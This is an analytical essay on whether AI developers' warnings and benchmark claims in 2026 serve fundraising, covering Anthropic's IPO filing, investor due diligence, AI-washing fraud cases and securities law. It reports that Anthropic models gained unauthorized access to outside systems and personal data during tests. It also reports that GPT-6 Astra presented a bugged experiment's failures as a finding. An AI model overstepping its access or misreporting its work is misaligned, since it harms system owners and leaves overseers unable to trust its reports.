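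This evidence shows that OpenAI had a motive, but it would have had the same motive in almost any month of 2026. None of these reports quotes an investor who was moved by the phrase or an employee who explained why Brockman used it. Brockman was also about to sell Astra to businesses and ChatGPT subscribers, and the Financial Times described the launch mainly as a contest with Anthropic. The presentation to investors from that month would be better evidence, but nobody has published it. If OpenAI used the AGI claim there to justify a higher price, that would clearly link the claim to fundraising.

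### Warnings as advertising

A developer can also suggest that its model is powerful by warning that it is dangerous. Only a very capable system could break into well-defended networks or escape human control, so critics argue that such warnings make the product look more impressive. Defenders reply that the people giving the warnings believe them and have suffered consequences for acting on them.

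Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there. In a widely read post after leaving, quoted in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (Forlini, 2026), Coxon wrote that AI developers' own staff sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon also accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which someone trying to promote them would be unlikely to do. Semafor reported that one of Coxon's former colleagues then put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%.

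This is good evidence that some staff are sincere, but it does not show that they are right, or that executives never use a sincere fear to promote the company. A chief executive can believe a warning and also notice that it impresses investors. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the company words, times or acts on its warnings differently when it has something to sell.

### Claude Mythos Preview

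In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. At the earlier pace of progress, a model this good would have arrived about seven months later, around November. But Epoch found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. Defenders need to discover flaws before they can repair them, so this evidence supported Anthropic's warning about attackers better than its promise to defenders.

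Other results also support the warning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small simulated network. The network was weakly defended, so the result is little evidence of what the model could do against well-protected companies. In July, Mythos and one researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic announced this result itself, but HAWK's designers, who had no reason to help Anthropic, withdrew their candidate the next day.

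#### What withholding a model proves

Refusing to sell a model costs developers with good models the most, so it isn't a credible signal in Spence's sense. Suppose that withholding a model for two months brings any developer publicity worth $500 million. A developer with an excellent model gives up $2 billion in sales, while one with a mediocre model gives up $100 million. Only the developer with the mediocre model comes out ahead, so a refusal to sell, taken alone, should make investors suspicious of the model's quality.

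Mythos was more convincing because outsiders could use it. If it had been mediocre, the selected organizations and the British government testers would have found out within weeks. The organizations may have been reluctant to criticize a company that gave them early access, but the testers had less reason to be.

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to limit access. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company acknowledges in its prospectus that it once underestimated how much computing power it would need. A company short of chips loses less by keeping an expensive model off the market than one with chips to spare. No published evidence shows that commercial reasons drove the decision.

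On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By then it had closed its $65 billion round and submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus. Investors therefore decided while Mythos was famous but unavailable. That timing would have suited a promoter, but a cautious developer would have followed the same sequence, using the two months to let others repair their software and to build the safeguards. It is not possible to tell from the dates alone which explanation is right. Investors paid a lower multiple of revenue in May than in February, which does not suggest that they were overly impressed.

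### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is a useful check on its public warnings, because the company is legally liable for errors in it. The website The State of AI pointed out beforehand that if the company played down the danger, the head of one of its own safety teams would be on record contradicting the filing. The site expected the lawyers to describe the risk of extinction in more familiar language.

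The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. According to the cover, an independent trust can generally elect most of the directors, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally. New shareholders who want Anthropic to spend less on safety therefore cannot get that by voting alone, but they can sell their shares, which would reduce what the company raises in its next share sale.

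The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to about 69,800 words. Meta's had 15,600, according to Mills, and the next longest in the comparison, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, had 50,400. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. It also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

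Some of these warnings are also capability claims. Anthropic cautioned that misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) could undermine its work because its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. An investor can read that as a danger or as a sign of extraordinary productivity. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's warning that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterward, which can be read in the same two ways.

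Other passages are harder to read as advertising. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' real systems during security tests, and that one had reached an individual's personal information. It found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had earlier counted three such incidents in 141,006 test runs and blamed a misconfigured test environment, The Next Web reported. The incidents show some skill on the models' part, but mostly poor control of the tests. Anthropic took about five months to notice the earliest case, and began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own agents.

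Mills also quotes Anthropic's admission to investors that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic linked this risk to its need to have the best models. A company that was only trying to look responsible would have had little reason to tell investors that its business could interfere with safety.

#### Too alarming or not alarming enough

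Mowshowitz read the whole filing and thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot." By this account, the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling its models as routine, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal business. It also plays down how much it would give up for safety. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

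The length of the risk section does not refute this, since Mowshowitz found much of the document repetitive boilerplate. The passages above also give no probability of catastrophe, whereas Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) also objects that the company had told shareholders a great deal about the risks to them but had told the public very little about the risks to everyone else.

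MIT Technology Review made nearly the opposite complaint, questioning whether readers could trust Anthropic's dramatic story about itself, according to a summary by Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). Most of the magazine's examples came from speeches. Earlier in October, co-founder Jack Clark had told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun. Another co-founder, Chris Olah, had told an audience at the Vatican that the company's researchers had found evidence of introspection in its models, and internal states that function like joy and fear. The magazine noted that many researchers would scoff at this. It called the company's messaging a master class in "narrative capture" and suggested that Anthropic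 would be easier to understand without the science fiction.

Both criticisms can be right if Anthropic speaks differently to different audiences. Clark's claim is dramatic, has no obvious test, and is harder to sue over than a prospectus. The company used more sober language in the filing and more hopeful language with retail investors. The founders' letter on Anthropic's IPO website predicted that AI, "if managed well," could bring cures for major diseases within reach. In the video for prospective shareholders, quoted by Inquisitr, Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles," and added that the company had to manage the risks carefully. The condition in each statement makes it hard to disprove, because if the benefits do not arrive, the failure can be blamed on poor management of AI.

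Amodei also sounded less worried on television that September. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, described an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked whether Amodei believed AI could kill all humans. By this account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation, and the closest he came to answering was to call the chance of things going wrong "not all that high." Few people would describe a 10% to 25% chance of extinction that way. Amodei may have lowered the estimate or had a milder event in mind. But Anthropic was two months from the largest IPO in history, so his answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company exaggerates danger whenever it needs money.

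Anthropic appealed to investors partly through its reputation as the careful developer, which required it to acknowledge danger while appearing to have it under control. Its critics attacked that reputation. On 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Nobel and Turing Prize winners had signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company." The signatories also included Beff Jezos, a leading voice for faster AI development, so they did not share a view of the danger. Nine days later, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described the company as losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it. The IPO still sold above its planned price range, which suggests that investors either discounted the criticism or cared more about growth.

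### Telling sincere warnings from promotion

A sincere developer and a promotional one will both publish alarming statements about a strong model, so these statements are weak evidence of which kind of developer made them. The observations below are more useful because they concern behavior that should differ between the two.

| What to observe | Sincere developer | Promotional developer | Anthropic in 2026 |
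|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of the dangerous model | Allows tests that could show the danger is small | Relies on its own demonstrations | Gave outside organizations access to Mythos; British government testers examined it |
| Wording for different audiences | Gives everyone similar odds | Varies the odds to suit the audience | Amodei's odds of 10% to 25%, then "not all that high" on television |
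| Profitable business that conflicts with the warning | Turns some of it down | Accepts it | Refused military uses and lost federal customers |
| Embarrassing incidents | Looks for them and publishes them | Publishes those that show off the model | Disclosed break-ins during tests, but searched only after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Binding rules | Supports rules that would cost it money | Prefers weak rules or none | Circulated a draft bill that safety advocates disliked |

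Anthropic's dispute with the military is the strongest evidence of its sincerity. The company refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could lose customers over the dispute however the case ends. It is hard to see the refusal as an easy way to impress investors, although it shows a commitment to limits on use rather than a belief that AI might cause extinction.

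A federal AI safety bill that Anthropic drafted is evidence on the other side. The company had given the draft to a few congressional offices, and it leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language and left out some things the company ultimately wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this reply and treats the choice of such a draft as a bad sign, since a first proposal tends to anchor later bargaining. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that the bill might be no better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. The same post credits Anthropic with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice, but a company can hold a sincere belief and still bargain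 for rules that suit it.

The timing of warnings would be a better test of whether fundraising matters. A researcher could collect every public warning by a developer's executives over several years, ask readers who do not know the dates to rate how alarming each one is, and compare the months before share sales with other months. The researcher would also have to account for launches, since executives talk more about danger when they have a new model to describe. The autumn of 2026 would give a mixed result, because Amodei urged the industry to slow down and gave Cooper that reassuring answer in the same month, September, equally close to the November share sale.

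## What investors check before they pay

A private company seeking money from professional investors can let them use its model, read its internal records and call its customers, so they don't have to rely on launch posts. How much they learn depends on which checks they run and how much time the company gives them.

### How to test a capability claim

An investor can write test tasks that the company has never seen and run them on the version of the model that customers get. The results show whether a published score came from the model having already seen that test's questions. With 100 tasks, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test can expose a large exaggeration but not a small one. If each task takes two hours to write and check, all 100 take 200 hours. The tasks are also hard to reuse, because the company can read any task that runs on its servers.

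To check whether the product is better than what customers can already buy, an investor can run a blind comparison like Arena's with their own questions and judges. If judges prefer one model 60% of the time, the investor needs about 200 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At ten minutes each, those comparisons take about 33 hours of judging.

Test questions are usually tidier than real work, so an investor can also ask a customer to try the model on its own tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the basic method, which is to choose tasks that people do regularly, see how well a model does them, and repeat the test as models improve. The trial shows how much correction the model's work needs, but it can easily take several weeks because the customer has to supply files, access and people to grade the results.

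None of these tests shows whether people are secretly doing the work, so the investor also picks past transactions at random and traces each one through the company's raw logs, noting which program or employee account acted and when. Contractors' invoices for the same month provide a second check. If software completes 93% of orders, a random sample of 20 will include five or more completed by people only about 1% of the time. A day's work can expose a large lie, provided the company doesn't choose the sample. The investor can also send 100 orders at once, which should slow a small team of people much more than it slows software.

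An investor can call customers to find out whether they pay, what they use the product for and whether they plan to renew. Ten half-hour calls take about a day, plus the time to arrange them. Companies suggest satisfied customers, so the investor should also find former ones. Customers usually can't say how the company does the work, and they may not care as long as it gets done.

### How much checking investors do

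The best-known figures on investors' habits predate the AI boom. NBER's *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2016) summarizes a survey of 885 venture capitalists, who answered between November 2015 and March 2016. The published study, *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019), reported that an average deal took 83 days to close, during which the firm spent 118 hours on due diligence and called ten references. Those hours also had to cover the company's market, finances and contracts, so the 200-hour private test set described above would not have fitted.

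Most investors also cared most about something other than technology. When asked for the most important factor in choosing an investment, 47% of firms named the management team and 37% named something about the business, such as its product, market or business model. These answers are self-reported and mostly concern ordinary start-ups whose products were easier to understand than a large AI model.

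The dates of recent AI rounds give only a rough idea of whether investors now check less. Anthropic announced its $65 billion round in May 2026, 16 days after the press reported early talks. But the talks may have started well before reporters heard of them, and some investors already knew the company from earlier rounds. OpenAI's autumn round was still open at least 77 days after the first reports, close to the survey's average. A long round does not prove that investors checked carefully, since the company may still be looking for more of them.

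#### Why small investors rely on the lead

In a large round, a lead investor usually negotiates the price and does most of the checking. Smaller investors see less, because the company has little reason to show its unpublished results to dozens of firms, some of which may also own shares in its rivals. Some small investors buy through a fund set up to hold shares in that one company, and the fund's manager may be the only one who sees the documents.

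Checking also makes less financial sense for them. Suppose a thorough technical check costs $500,000 and has a 2% chance of finding a problem in time to save the investor 30% of its money. The check is worth 0.6% of the investment on average, so it makes financial sense only for investments above about $83 million. Someone investing $20 million would spend $500,000 to save an average of $120,000, and would do better to follow a lead investor who is putting in $2 billion.

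Other investors can rely on the lead investor's checks if the lead has been careful and wants the same thing they do. But a lead that already owns shares in the company or sells it chips may have other reasons to want the deal. The logs may also go uninspected if every investor assumes that another has inspected them.

### Nate

Nate was a New York start-up whose app was supposed to buy an item from any online shop after a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases. In April 2025, the SEC sued Saniger, and federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and no court has established the allegations below.

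According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger raised more than $42 million. Two venture capital funds invested $4 million each in March and April 2020. A second round closed in June 2021 and raised about $34 million, including another $5.4 million from one of those funds. Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the 2021 investors.

| Period | What Saniger told investors | What the SEC alleges |
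|---|---|---|
| First round, 2019–2020 | An average order took 10 seconds to process | People processed the orders, which took much longer |
| First round, February 2020 | The automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and above 99% for the main target customers and sites | People completed virtually all orders |
| Second round, spring 2021 | Neural networks bought from websites "in the same way consumers do" | An employee told Saniger in June that the automation rate was "essentially zero" |

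*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the prosecutors' press release, says hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, sometimes justifying this by calling the figures a trade secret. The SEC adds that engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. Saniger also allegedly provided a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's orders quickly.

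One of the funds tried to check before investing in 2020. Its employee bought something through the app and asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. The purchase went through, and Saniger replied with the figures of 93% to 97%. The employee had no independent way to check that answer, because a successful purchase doesn't show whether a person or the software placed the order. If the SEC is right, the logs of 20 random orders would have exposed the problem within a day. By the second round the app was open to the public, so investors could also have ordered under names that were not on the VIP list and sent many orders at once.

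In the fall of 2021, Nate began using bots for some orders, although Saniger had earlier told investors that the company did not rely on them. The bots were simple programs that worked only on websites they had been set up for. In June 2022, an article in The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The company then failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all the money they had put in.

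The cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, when the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed them in *The First Real Test*. Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference set for 5 November. The SEC's civil case had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him with the papers in Spain.

If the allegations are true, Saniger made false statements about Nate in pitch decks and in answers to investors' questions. That would tie the statements directly to fundraising, whereas any such link in the disputes over GPT-6 Astra and Llama 4 has to be inferred from dates. But Nate's claim was about how it processed orders, which outsiders could not see. OpenAI or Anthropic would find it much harder to secretly use people to do the work of a model that answers millions of customers within seconds.

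### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company that sold custom-made apps, raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025. The problem with its revenue is better documented than the common claim that it was another case of humans posing as AI.

Builder.ai's AI claims had been in dispute since at least August 2019, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated how much of its app-building it had automated and relied mostly on human engineers. The company described its approach as "human-assisted AI", which made it hard to say how much automation it was promising. Investors provided most of the company's $450 million in funding after the article appeared, so they either satisfied themselves that the technology had improved or did not think the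 question mattered much.

After the collapse, social media posts and then news sites claimed that Builder.ai's AI assistant, Natasha, had really been 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, spoke to former employees in June 2025 and concluded that this was false. Builder.ai had many developers, but they built customers' apps, which was the service it sold. A separate team had built real AI tools, including Natasha. The company may still have overstated what those tools could do, but that is a different accusation from the one against Nate.

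Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that Builder.ai had cut its sales figure for 2024 from about $220 million to about $55 million. A lender, Viola Credit, had seized $37 million from Builder.ai's accounts, which left the company without enough cash to continue. Bloomberg also reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe Innovation, had billed each other for similar amounts between 2021 and 2024, which made Builder.ai's sales look larger. VerSe denied this.

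Testing Natasha would not have revealed any of this. An investor would have had to match invoices to bank payments, ask customers what they had received, and check whether any large customer was also a supplier. People who remember Builder.ai as a fake-AI scandal may therefore draw the wrong lesson and inspect the model more closely while still trusting the accounts.

### Testing models on real work

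Epoch AI, which also compares developers' scores with its own, has shown how an investor might test a working model. Epoch gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The models have to find the relevant information and use tools themselves. Human graders judge the results against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand over the task to the model.

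In November 2026 Epoch published the results for six recent models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82% on the hand-graded tasks. An investor who looked only at the index would have missed that 17-point gap. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

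An overall index can also hide differences between kinds of work. For the previous generation of models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 points on the index and Fable 5.1 at 164. But Astra scored three points lower than Fable on software engineering, and that score matters more to an investor who mainly cares about sales to programmers.

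Human graders can catch errors that a simple automatic check might pass. In the October version of the study, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the length limit for other models' answers set too low. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so an investor should not let a model grade itself.

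#### Average scores and finished work

Fable's 82% does not mean it can do 82% of Epoch's work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only 14% of the time (0.82^10), and with 20 requirements only 2% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but other tests show a similar pattern. On a June 2026 test of office work by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 met more requirements than any other model but met every requirement on just 3% of tasks.

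For an investor, finished work is often the more useful measure, because a customer saves less if an employee has to find and fix the mistakes. The Remote Labor Index measures finished work directly. Human judges compare a model's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's, and count the projects on which the model did at least as well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Progress has been fast even by this strict standard, since the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% when the index began.

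#### How far to trust the ranking

Epoch's sample is small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October version had 11 tasks. If the November version had about as many, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error would be 7.5 points (25/√11). Fable's true lead on work of this kind could then be from about 2 to 32 points.

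The ranking also depends on which kinds of work the test covers. *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, written with 14 specialist companies. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that same month that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on these tasks, though it did badly at software engineering. Astra can lead on GDPx and still trail at Epoch because the two tests cover different jobs. An investor should therefore choose tasks from the industries expected to provide the company's future revenue.

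Grading takes time as well. If six models each do 11 tasks and a grader spends an hour on each result, the grading alone takes 66 hours, more than half the time that investors in Gompers and colleagues' survey spent on a whole deal. Comparing only two models would take 22 hours, which a single investor could fit into even a fast round.

### What revenue and usage add

Many investors would reply that they don't need these tests because customers have already tried the models. A business that renews a large contract has used the model for its own work and decided it is worth the price. Anthropic's revenue reflects a huge number of such decisions, which cover more real work than any benchmark. A developer also can't raise its revenue for long by choosing a convenient harness or publishing only the best of 27 variants.

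For an established developer this is a strong argument, though revenue figures need checking too. Builder.ai's reported revenue turned out to be about four times too high. Low prices can also inflate demand. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss exceeded its revenue in the third quarter. Much of its spending goes on future models, but its sales still do not show that customers would pay the full cost.

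Usage can also look healthy when the claim about AI is false. Nate's customers received their goods, so they had no reason to complain that a person had placed the order. Nate's costs would have revealed more. If a contractor spends ten minutes on each order at $6 an hour, every order costs $1 in wages, and ten times as many orders cost ten times as much. With software, each extra order costs much less. An investor should ask for the full cost of serving one customer, including contractors, and see how it changes as sales grow.

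Revenue is weaker evidence about a developer's future models, because its next model may fall behind a rival's. To judge future models, investors have to rely on early tests of unreleased models and on the developer's record of meeting its own forecasts.

Companies without products have no revenue or usage to examine. Before Thinking Machines Lab had anything to sell, for example, investors could not call its customers or compare its product with a rival's. They could still judge the founders' earlier work. In a survey by Gompers and colleagues, venture capitalists ranked the management team first more often than any other factor.

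## What the law says about capability claims

Investors who bought shares because of a false capability claim can sue the seller, and the SEC and federal prosecutors can also bring cases. US law is stricter for companies that sell shares to the public than for those that sell them privately, so a developer faces stricter rules as it grows.

### Private sales and Rule 10b-5

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, covers every sale of shares, including a private funding round. It forbids false statements about material facts, as well as half-truths, in which a seller says something accurate but leaves out a fact that buyers need to avoid being misled. In 2018 the SEC used the rule against Theranos, a private company that had raised more than $700 million, over claims about what its portable blood analyzer could do.

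A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. The Supreme Court has refused to set a numerical threshold for this. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company argued that the reports it had received of a side effect were too few to be statistically significant, and the Court held that they could still be material. A developer that invented a two-point lead over a rival therefore could not defend itself just by pointing to the benchmark's margin of error. It could still argue that investors who pay 22 times revenue for a company care little about two points on one test.

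An investor who sues must also prove intent to deceive, although most courts accept recklessness, which means ignoring an obvious risk that a statement is false. An honest mistake in a benchmark run is not enough, and neither is a need for money. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), a federal appeals court in New York held that investors cannot prove intent from motives that nearly all corporate insiders have, such as wanting a high share price. If investors alleged only that OpenAI was raising money when it published GPT-6 Astra's scores, their complaint would probably fail. The SEC has an easier task because it can also bring cases over careless misstatements in a sale of shares.

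Leaving out a poor score is legally much safer for a developer than inflating one. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. An investor who objected to Astra's missing GDPval score would have to identify a sentence in the launch post that the omission made misleading.

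Investors in a private company also have to show that they relied on the claim and lost money because of it. Courts usually presume reliance when shares trade on an efficient market, since the price reflects what the company has said publicly. Private shares have no such price, so each investor has to prove reliance. The purchase contract may make this harder by stating that the buyer relied only on the promises written in it. An investor who cares about a benchmark score can ask the company to include it in the contract, along with the test harness and reasoning effort used to get it.

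### Which claims are puffery

Courts dismiss complaints about puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The table applies these rules to three statements by a hypothetical developer.

| Statement | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified," when the company had measured 60% | Actionable | The claim is precise and false, and the company's own records show that it knew |
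| "Our model scored 80% and its rival scored 70%," without saying that only the first ran in a custom harness | Doubtful | Both numbers are true, but readers may assume that the conditions were the same |
| "The world's most intelligent model" | Usually safe | There is no agreed way to measure intelligence |

The answer for the second statement depends partly on what else investors could find out. OpenAI included a footnote about the harness it used for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize published a lower score the same day. Both would help OpenAI if an investor sued over its comparison with older models. A developer that didn't disclose its settings anywhere would have a weaker defense.

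Numbers can also turn puffery into a factual claim. In the advertising case *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became misleading once Papa John's ran advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with its rivals'. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the slogan influenced customers. OpenAI cited three benchmark scores beside its similar phrase about Astra. An investor could argue that the scores gave the phrase a factual meaning, but would then have to show that the phrase was false and that it mattered to investors.

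### Limits on publicity around an IPO

Once a company decides to go public, the Securities Act of 1933 also restricts when it may promote its shares, even if its statements are true, so that investors decide from the prospectus and not from earlier publicity. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, by a former equities banker who is not a lawyer and has money in Anthropic, describes three phases.

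| Phase | What the company may do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the public filing | Make no offers of the shares to the public | Until 26 October 2026 | Current phase |
| After filing, before the SEC declares the filing effective | Hold investor meetings and circulate a preliminary prospectus | 26 October to 18 November | Not reached |
| After the filing takes effect | Sell the shares; prospectus delivery rules apply for another 25 days | From 18 November | Not reached |

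Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT since 19 November, and its 25-day period runs until mid-December. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft IPO filing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the listing had moved to 2027 and called that month an "ill-advised moment to go public," as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Until it lists, OpenAI can sell shares privately under separate exemptions.

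The first phase is the strictest, because the law defines an "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that merely prepares the market for a sale. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping." Among several exceptions, Rule 135 lets a company announce a planned offering in a bare notice, and Anthropic cited it when it disclosed its confidential draft in June. Rule 163A protects statements made more than 30 days before the filing, provided they do not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them from circulating during those 30 days. A confidential draft does not count as a filing. So if OpenAI files in 2027, its September remarks about the "AGI era" should be safe from a gun-jumping complaint, even if they interested investors.

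Developers that launch models every few weeks depend more on Rule 169, which exempts ordinary business communications by companies that are not yet public. The rule, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), covers factual information about the business and "advertisements of, or other information about, the issuer's products or services." The company must have published similar information before, and the new release must be consistent with past ones in timing, manner and form. The information must also be meant for people such as customers, not for investors, and come from the staff who usually provide it.

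Rule 169 does not cover forecasts. The title of Rule 168, which is for companies that already report to the SEC, includes "forward-looking information", and the title of Rule 169 does not (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). A company preparing its IPO can therefore announce what its new model does, but it needs some other exception to make predictions about its next one.

### Anthropic's launch during its offering

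Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and launched its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced the start of its roadshow, the series of meetings at which a company presents its shares to investors. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the prospectus has to be public for at least 15 days before a roadshow, so 10 November was the earliest the roadshow could begin. Journalists immediately connected the launch to the stock market listing, as in Reuters' *Anthropic Launches Powerful New Models Ahead of Wall Street Debut* (2026).

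The launch post fits most of Rule 169's conditions. Anthropic had announced its earlier models in the same way, and this launch came 48 days after that of Claude Opus 5.5, close to the company's usual gap. Much of the post addressed customers, giving prices of $8 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens, and explaining how organizations could apply for access to Mythos.

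Other parts of the post would interest investors at least as much. Anthropic wrote that the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Few customers need to do either, but both results suggest that later models will be able to do valuable research. Still, these claims are statements about past tests, not forecasts, and developers routinely include such results in launch posts even when they aren't raising money.

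Rule 169 does not protect anything a company publishes as part of its offering activities, or any communication that belongs to "a plan or scheme to evade" the publicity rules. An internal message saying that the company had moved the launch to help sell shares would be strong evidence that either exclusion applies. Before the launch, a reader of Financial Samurai who had played poker with an Anthropic employee passed on the employee's guess that the company would probably release its newest model during the roadshow. That is gossip, and people could have guessed the same from the calendar. Anthropic could discuss the new models at the roadshow without losing protection for the original post, because the rule treats each release of the same information separately.

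The launch post was therefore probably lawful publicity, but the point is not settled. Before the SEC wrote the present rules in 2005, lawyers had struggled to classify some communications, including press releases about imminent product launches, according to the legal news site Mondaq (2006). The rules gave companies clearer conditions, but these still depend on purpose and past practice. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said in May 2026 that the "spider web of gun-jumping prohibitions and exceptions remains difficult to maneuver," according to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (2026). He asked for public comments by 27 July on reforming them. OpenAI may therefore go public under looser limits than Anthropic did.

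If a court found that a launch post was an illegal offer, people who had bought shares from the company would have up to a year to return them for a refund. Anthropic's shares were well above their offer price at the start of December, so no buyer would want a refund. The SEC can also delay an offering or make a company put the publicity into its prospectus. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders during the company's IPO. Google added the interview to its prospectus and so took on liability for what they had said.

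### Liability for the prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act makes the company strictly liable for material errors and omissions in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Investors do not have to show that anyone meant to deceive them or, usually, that they read the document. If a developer's prospectus gave a benchmark score of 80% and the true score was 60%, the company could not defend itself by proving that an engineer had made an honest mistake.

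An investor who sues over an error in a prospectus can generally recover the difference between the price they paid, up to the offer price, and the price at which they sold, or the shares' value when they sued if they still held them. Anthropic and its stockholders sold 1.127 billion shares in the IPO, including those in the banks' option. If an error in the prospectus came to light and the shares fell from $83 to $60, the damages could reach about $26 billion (1.127 billion × $23). Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

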